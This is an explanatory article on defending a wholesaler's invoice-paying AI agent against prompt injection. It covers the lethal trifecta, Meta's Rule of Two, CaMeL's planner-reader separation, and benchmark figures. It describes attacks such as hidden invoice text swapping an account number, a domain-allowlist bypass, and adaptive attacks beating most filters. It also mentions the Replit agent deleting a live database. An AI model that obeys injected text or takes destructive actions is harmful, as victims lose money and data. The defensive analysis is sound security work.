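One rule of thumb helps a company choose what to remove. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent with all three. If one is missing, the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to give the agent instructions or no way to get the data out.

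Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the outgoing channel is generally the easiest to cut. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a ChatGPT setting that does this. The setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and disables deep research, agent mode and file downloads, so the user gives up much of the product. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that no data will leak.

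Outgoing channels are hard to close completely. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, could by default contact only approved domains. Willison describes how PromptArmor got around this restriction. Anthropic's own domain was approved, so hostile text could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account there. Anyone who draws up a list of approved domains should consider who can receive data at each one, as well as who owns it.

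The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Suppose an agent reads suppliers' emails and can cancel purchase orders, but can't send anything outside the company. An attacker could still email it instructions to cancel orders, which could leave the warehouse without stock.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

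- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

The accounts-payable agent has all three, so under this rule it needs supervision, such as human approval. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule's inclusion of changes of state. Posting as simonw in a thread of the same title on the forum Hacker News, he added that an agent with only A and C can still do harm. For example, an agent might read messages from hauliers and move their slots at the wholesaler's loading bays. It holds no private data, but one hostile message could cancel a day's deliveries. An assessor could bring this agent under the rule by calling the booking system "sensitive", but then almost any system worth changing is sensitive, and the rule amounts to supervising any agent that reads outsiders'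 text and can change something.

Meta presents the rule as protection against the worst results of prompt injection, not against agents' own mistakes. Nobody had attacked the Replit agent that deleted a live database, so B and C were enough for it to cause the damage.

### Narrower permissions

If the agent has to keep a tool, the wholesaler can restrict what the tool accepts. If the payment function pays only the account already in the supplier's record, up to the unpaid balance of a purchase order, an outsider has little to gain from hijacking the agent. Someone has to write and maintain these limits, and the agent will fail on legitimate requests they exclude, such as paying for a rush order that nobody entered in the system. Hostile text can also still manipulate the agent as easily as before into actions the limits allow.

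Limits are harder to write for an agent that does general work. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, adapted a permission system named Progent to an agent that runs shell commands. The adapted version allowed only the actions on a list derived from the user's request. It reduced one measure of useful work by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models tested, without a measurable gain in security. One shell command can do many different things, which probably makes a good list hard to write. Limits are much easier to write for a payment function with a few arguments.

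### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Separating contexts removes paths only if free text can't pass between them. Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, which enforces such a separation within a single task. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and act while another reads untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *ToolFence* (2026) both describe how it works. Suppose a clerk asks for payment of invoice 1183 if it matches its purchase order:

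1. A privileged model reads only the clerk's request and writes a short program in restricted Python: fetch the invoice, extract the amount, compare it with the order and pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. It doesn't show the invoice to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
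4. The interpreter labels the amount with its origin and carries the label through later calculations.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy.

When a program combines two values, the result carries the labels of both:

origin(x + y) = origin(x) ∪ origin(y)

A payment policy might then require that

origin(account number) ⊆ {supplier record}

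so that the interpreter blocks any payment whose account number came from elsewhere. Suppose white text in the invoice makes the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. That text can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never sees it. But the program might already include a step that passes the extracted number to the payment function. Separating the models wouldn't prevent that payment. The policy check would, because the number's label shows that it came from the invoice.

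*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with and without its policy check. Without the check, 138 of 141 injections in one category of attack succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL blocked every attack when the check was on, but completed far fewer tasks. Two more injections succeeded without the check in a task where the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file requested, with an instruction for each tool, which gave the file's writer control of the plan.

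### CaMeL's results and its successors

*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that two injections were recorded as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the agent made a payment as instructed by a document the user had asked it to act on. CaMeL's designers had excluded this kind of attack from those it was meant to stop. The other was a false alarm, because the benchmark counted an accurate quotation from hotel reviews as a successful attack.

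*AutoDojo* (2026) provides independent results on AgentDojo, with newly generated attacks:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |

Task completion is measured without an attack. CaMeL made these models much safer, but they completed between a third and three-fifths fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this loss comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing programs. The smaller loss for GPT-5.4-mini fits that prediction, though one model is weak evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2 percent of the tasks with no defence, and attacks on it succeeded 1.8 percent of the time, the same rate as for GPT-5.4-mini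 with CaMeL. Against these attacks, a company would have done better to choose the resistant model. CaMeL's advantage is that its policy still applies when an attacker finds wording that the model can't resist.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence*, partly because the programs it generates are longer than ordinary tool calls. *PlanGuard* (2026) uses a related design in which an isolated planner predicts the agent's actions and a second model checks deviations. It needs two extra model calls, and the planner can't judge a value that depends on outside content, such as an amount that appears only on the invoice.

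How well CaMeL protects a company depends on how faithfully the company implements it. *INFUSE* put a CaMeL-style gate in front of shell commands, without CaMeL's interpreter or quarantined model, and the attack success rate barely changed. The paper applies this finding only to its own adaptation, not to CaMeL itself. A different problem in systems of several agents is that a planning model may read an injected instruction directly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an email agent in which this lets the attacker change the plan.

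Later designs try to reduce these drawbacks. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. A rule could forbid a payment after a change of bank details until someone confirms the change. Another design, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security while completing as many tasks as an undefended agent, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*. If other researchers can reproduce that result, it would remove the main objection to CaMeL.

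For the wholesaler's routine invoices, however, CaMeL would write the same program several hundred times a week, when a programmer could write it once. CaMeL is more useful for employees' requests, which differ from day to day and come from people the company trusts.

### Approval by people who have stopped reading

Human approval can stop any kind of harmful action, including accidents, if the person notices the problem. It takes staff time and delays the work. When it fails, it is usually because people see so many harmless requests that they stop reading them.

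Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best figures on how carefully people review an agent's permission prompts. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 percent of prompts, but this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts were probably harmless. In a controlled test, a research vendor hired by Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

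An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6 percent. Anthropic has an interest in these results because it was making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Employees who have to answer for real losses may be more careful.

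If she isn't, the effect on the wholesaler's losses is large. The earlier estimate of £32,000 a year from attacks assumed that the clerk catches 80 percent of the bad payments. At 13.6 percent, the loss would be

200 × 2% × 86.4% × £40,000 = £138,240

Asking for approval less often helps, but even early in a session, five in six testers approved the dangerous command. The kind of request may matter more. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users may simply have disliked many of the plans, but a plan gives them something to judge. The wholesaler should therefore show its clerk a whole payment, with the order, the delivery record and any difference between them, instead of asking her to approve each tool call.

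For changes of bank details, the clerk should have to make a check that the invoice can't influence. The form could require the name of the person she reached on the phone number already on file, so that she can't honestly complete it without calling. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary. If the agent chose which payments to refer for approval, an attacker could manipulate it into not referring a fraudulent one.

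### Filters and attackers who adapt

A filter on incoming text is easy to add and stops crude attacks, but it discards some harmless documents and misses well-worded attacks. Vendors often claim that their filters catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate Willison calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. If 5 percent of attacks get through and each new wording is an independent attempt, an attacker who tries 14 wordings has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

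The attempts are unlikely to be independent, because attackers learn from failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who did so. Some of the attackers were programs that repeatedly revised their text, and others were people in an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

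Two of the defences changed only the prompt, either by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Against these, attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2 percent with the fixed set to 96 percent with adapted attacks. Adapted attacks also got past three of the four detectors more than 90 percent of the time and past the fourth 71 percent of the time. In a subset of cases attempted by both people and a search program, the program succeeded in 69 percent and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

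These attackers had two advantages that a criminal may lack: plenty of computing power and a search program that received each detector's confidence score. Someone who emails the wholesaler learns only whether a payment arrives. But if the wholesaler uses a public product, the criminal can practise on his own copy. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. The wholesaler could reasonably install one, but shouldn't increase the agent's payment limit as a result.

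None of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* was a design like CaMeL. Five of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on that paper, so leaving such designs out isn't independent evidence that CaMeL would have survived the attacks.

### A more resistant model

Changing the model is often the easiest improvement. Published attack rates are many times higher for some models than for others, and the wholesaler may need to change only one line of its configuration. It may pay more per token and will have to repeat its tests. In *INFUSE*, the only added defence that measurably improved security was one built into the model.

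A model that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones. Its resistance also doesn't protect against stolen credentials, or against a false statement that the operator's instructions require it to accept as true.

### Making mistakes reversible

Some harmful actions will get past every check. Jin and colleagues note that deleting, overwriting, sending and publishing can have irreversible effects. They recommend confirmation, cancellation where the system supports it, and a harness that refuses to act when a check fails. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, and keeping earlier versions so that operators can restore a known good state.

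For the wholesaler, this could mean releasing payments on the next working day and keeping every old version of a supplier's record. The main drawbacks are extra storage, slower payment and some lost discounts for paying early. A delay helps only if someone checks the payments before they go out. In the example of the false collection company, the real supplier complained 34 days after the payment, so a one-day wait alone would not have stopped it. A daily list of first payments to new accounts would have given a clerk a reason to check it during that day.

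A spending limit caps the loss while nobody is looking:

largest loss = daily limit × days until someone checks

With a limit of £50,000 a day and no check from Friday to Monday, the wholesaler could lose £150,000. Whether it can recover the money depends partly on who received it. If the agent pays a genuine supplier twice, the wholesaler can deduct the excess from the next invoice, but a criminal will withdraw the money. Restricting payments to accounts on file therefore stops some attacks and makes many mistakes recoverable.

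The wholesaler can't recall a price list once a competitor has read it, so it has to protect confidential data by limiting the agent's access and outgoing channels. For other kinds of damage, it needs a rehearsed procedure for revoking the agent's keys, cancelling queued payments, restoring records and tracing what else the malicious text reached. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise testing such procedures in advance and keeping logs where agents can't write to them. An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence the procedure depends on.

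### Three positions on what is enough

Some developers expect training and layers of safeguards to make successful attacks rare enough to accept. Businesses accept small rates of card fraud and clerical error, and a slightly vulnerable agent may still be safer than an exhausted employee. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, which includes the classifier. The attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode was 5.83 percent.

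The attacks had been tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the newer models were not tested against attacks adapted to them. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to give the same result, 72 scenarios without a success are consistent with a true success rate of up to 4.1 percent. Without auto mode, attacks on the newer Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, equivalent to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models therefore resisted nearly all the attacks without the added layers, which supports the case for training but provides little evidence of how much those layers help. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

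Other researchers want guarantees from software outside the model. Willison argues that attackers will find the 1 percent of attacks that get through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious package whose installation looks like a normal step in testing a program. *The Attacker Moves Second* is the best evidence for this position, because it shows that a low success rate for old attacks can mean very little. But a guarantee covers only what someone has written into a policy. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks in independent tests, and it can't establish whether an invoice is true.

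The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply established security practice to agents: minimal rights, several overlapping controls, monitoring and recovery plans. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP likewise advises companies to assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach. This approach works with any model and also covers thefts such as the one from Drift's customers, in which the attackers didn't need to deceive a model. But the agencies give well over a hundred recommendations without prioritizing them or providing measurements of their effects, and a small company can't follow them all. They also repeatedly recommend human approval without explaining how to keep the reviewer attentive.

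These positions are closer than their advocates' arguments suggest. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the CaMeL paper and *The Attacker Moves Second*, and contributed to Anthropic's article on auto mode. The main disagreement is about whether a low attack success rate is enough, which depends on how much one successful attack can cost. A rate of one in a thousand is good enough for an agent that can lose £60 at a time, but if an agent can send £2 million to a stranger, the wholesaler needs a limit that no wording can change.

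### Whether to use agents only for low-risk tasks

Until security practices mature, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency gains. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The wholesaler can estimate the efficiency gains it would give up by following this advice.

Suppose the wholesaler receives 50,000 invoices a year, of which 10 percent are exceptions such as part-deliveries. By hand, a routine invoice takes two minutes and an exception takes fifteen. At £25 an hour, the work costs £68,750 a year. If ordinary code pays the routine invoices, an agent can gather the documents for each exception and leave the decision to a clerk. If this cuts the clerk's time to eight minutes per exception, the labour costs about £16,700 a year. The wholesaler has then followed the advice and still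 cut its labour cost by about three-quarters.

The clerk's remaining time costs £16,700, which a fully autonomous agent would save. Attacks and errors cost £72,000 a year in the earlier example, so keeping the clerk saves more than it costs if she and the code prevent a quarter of that loss. If 60 percent of the invoices are exceptions, her time costs £100,000, more than she could save even by preventing every loss in the estimate.

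On these invented figures, following the advice costs little for a company with regular work and a lot for one that mainly handles exceptions, where agents are most useful. The second company could reasonably depart from the advice for small, reversible payments and raise the limit as evidence accumulates, which fits the guidance's recommendation to deploy gradually. But averages don't justify departing from the advice for a payment large enough to bankrupt the company.

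### The accounts-payable agent, redesigned

In the redesigned system, a clerk looks up suppliers' websites instead of the agent. The clerk also makes all changes to bank details, after calling the number on file. Yes-or-no fields that only clerks can edit, such as "sends credit notes separately", replace the free-text notes.

| Design | Sources outsiders can write to | Actions | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
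| Original agent | Emails, PDFs, web pages, vendor notes | Change bank details, schedule payment, send email, save note | 16 |
| Without web pages or changes of bank details | Emails, PDFs, vendor notes | Schedule payment, send email, save note | 9 |
| Without free-text notes | Emails, PDFs | Schedule payment, send email | 4 |

Next, the wholesaler separates reading from acting. A model without tools reads each email and PDF and fills in a form with the invoice number, order number, amount and type of request. Ordinary code compares the form with the purchase order and the warehouse's count of what arrived. If they agree, the code schedules a payment to the account on file. It accepts each invoice number only once and stays within a daily limit. It also answers common questions with fixed replies, which it sends only to the address on file.

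The count is still four, because text in an email or PDF can still influence a payment or a reply through the values on the form. But that text can no longer determine the action, the recipient or the account. A hostile invoice could make the model misread £4,800 as £8,400, but the code would reject the higher figure unless the order and the delivery supported it. An attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox would receive the fixed replies and might learn when a payment is due.

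Exceptions go to an assistant that can read the correspondence and draft a recommendation but can't pay or send anything. An attacker can reach it by sending an invoice that doesn't match, and its draft may then mislead the clerk. Her screen should therefore show the code's comparison first and link to the original documents. She judges about 20 exceptions each working day, few enough to read properly if the wholesaler gives her the time. The count leaves out other risks, such as a vendor that stores the wholesaler's tokens or a caller who deceives a clerk.

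The hardest remaining case is an invoice that is false but well formed. It comes from a real supplier, quotes a real order, requests payment to the usual account and contains no instructions to a model. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds that four independent systems, CaMeL among them, leave much the same few cases unsolved, including payments that a document directs. It interprets these unsolved cases as a limit of tracking where data comes from. Such tracking can show that an amount came from the supplier, but not that the wholesaler owes it.

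The warehouse's count catches a supplier who bills for 300 cases and delivers 280. It can't verify a consultant's invoice for 40 hours, because nothing arrives at the warehouse. Tolerances leave another gap. If the code accepts prices up to 2 percent above the order, a supplier who always adds 1.9 percent will never trigger a review, and would collect an extra £95,000 a year on £5 million of annual purchases. The wholesaler could detect this without a language model by adding up each supplier's price differences every quarter.
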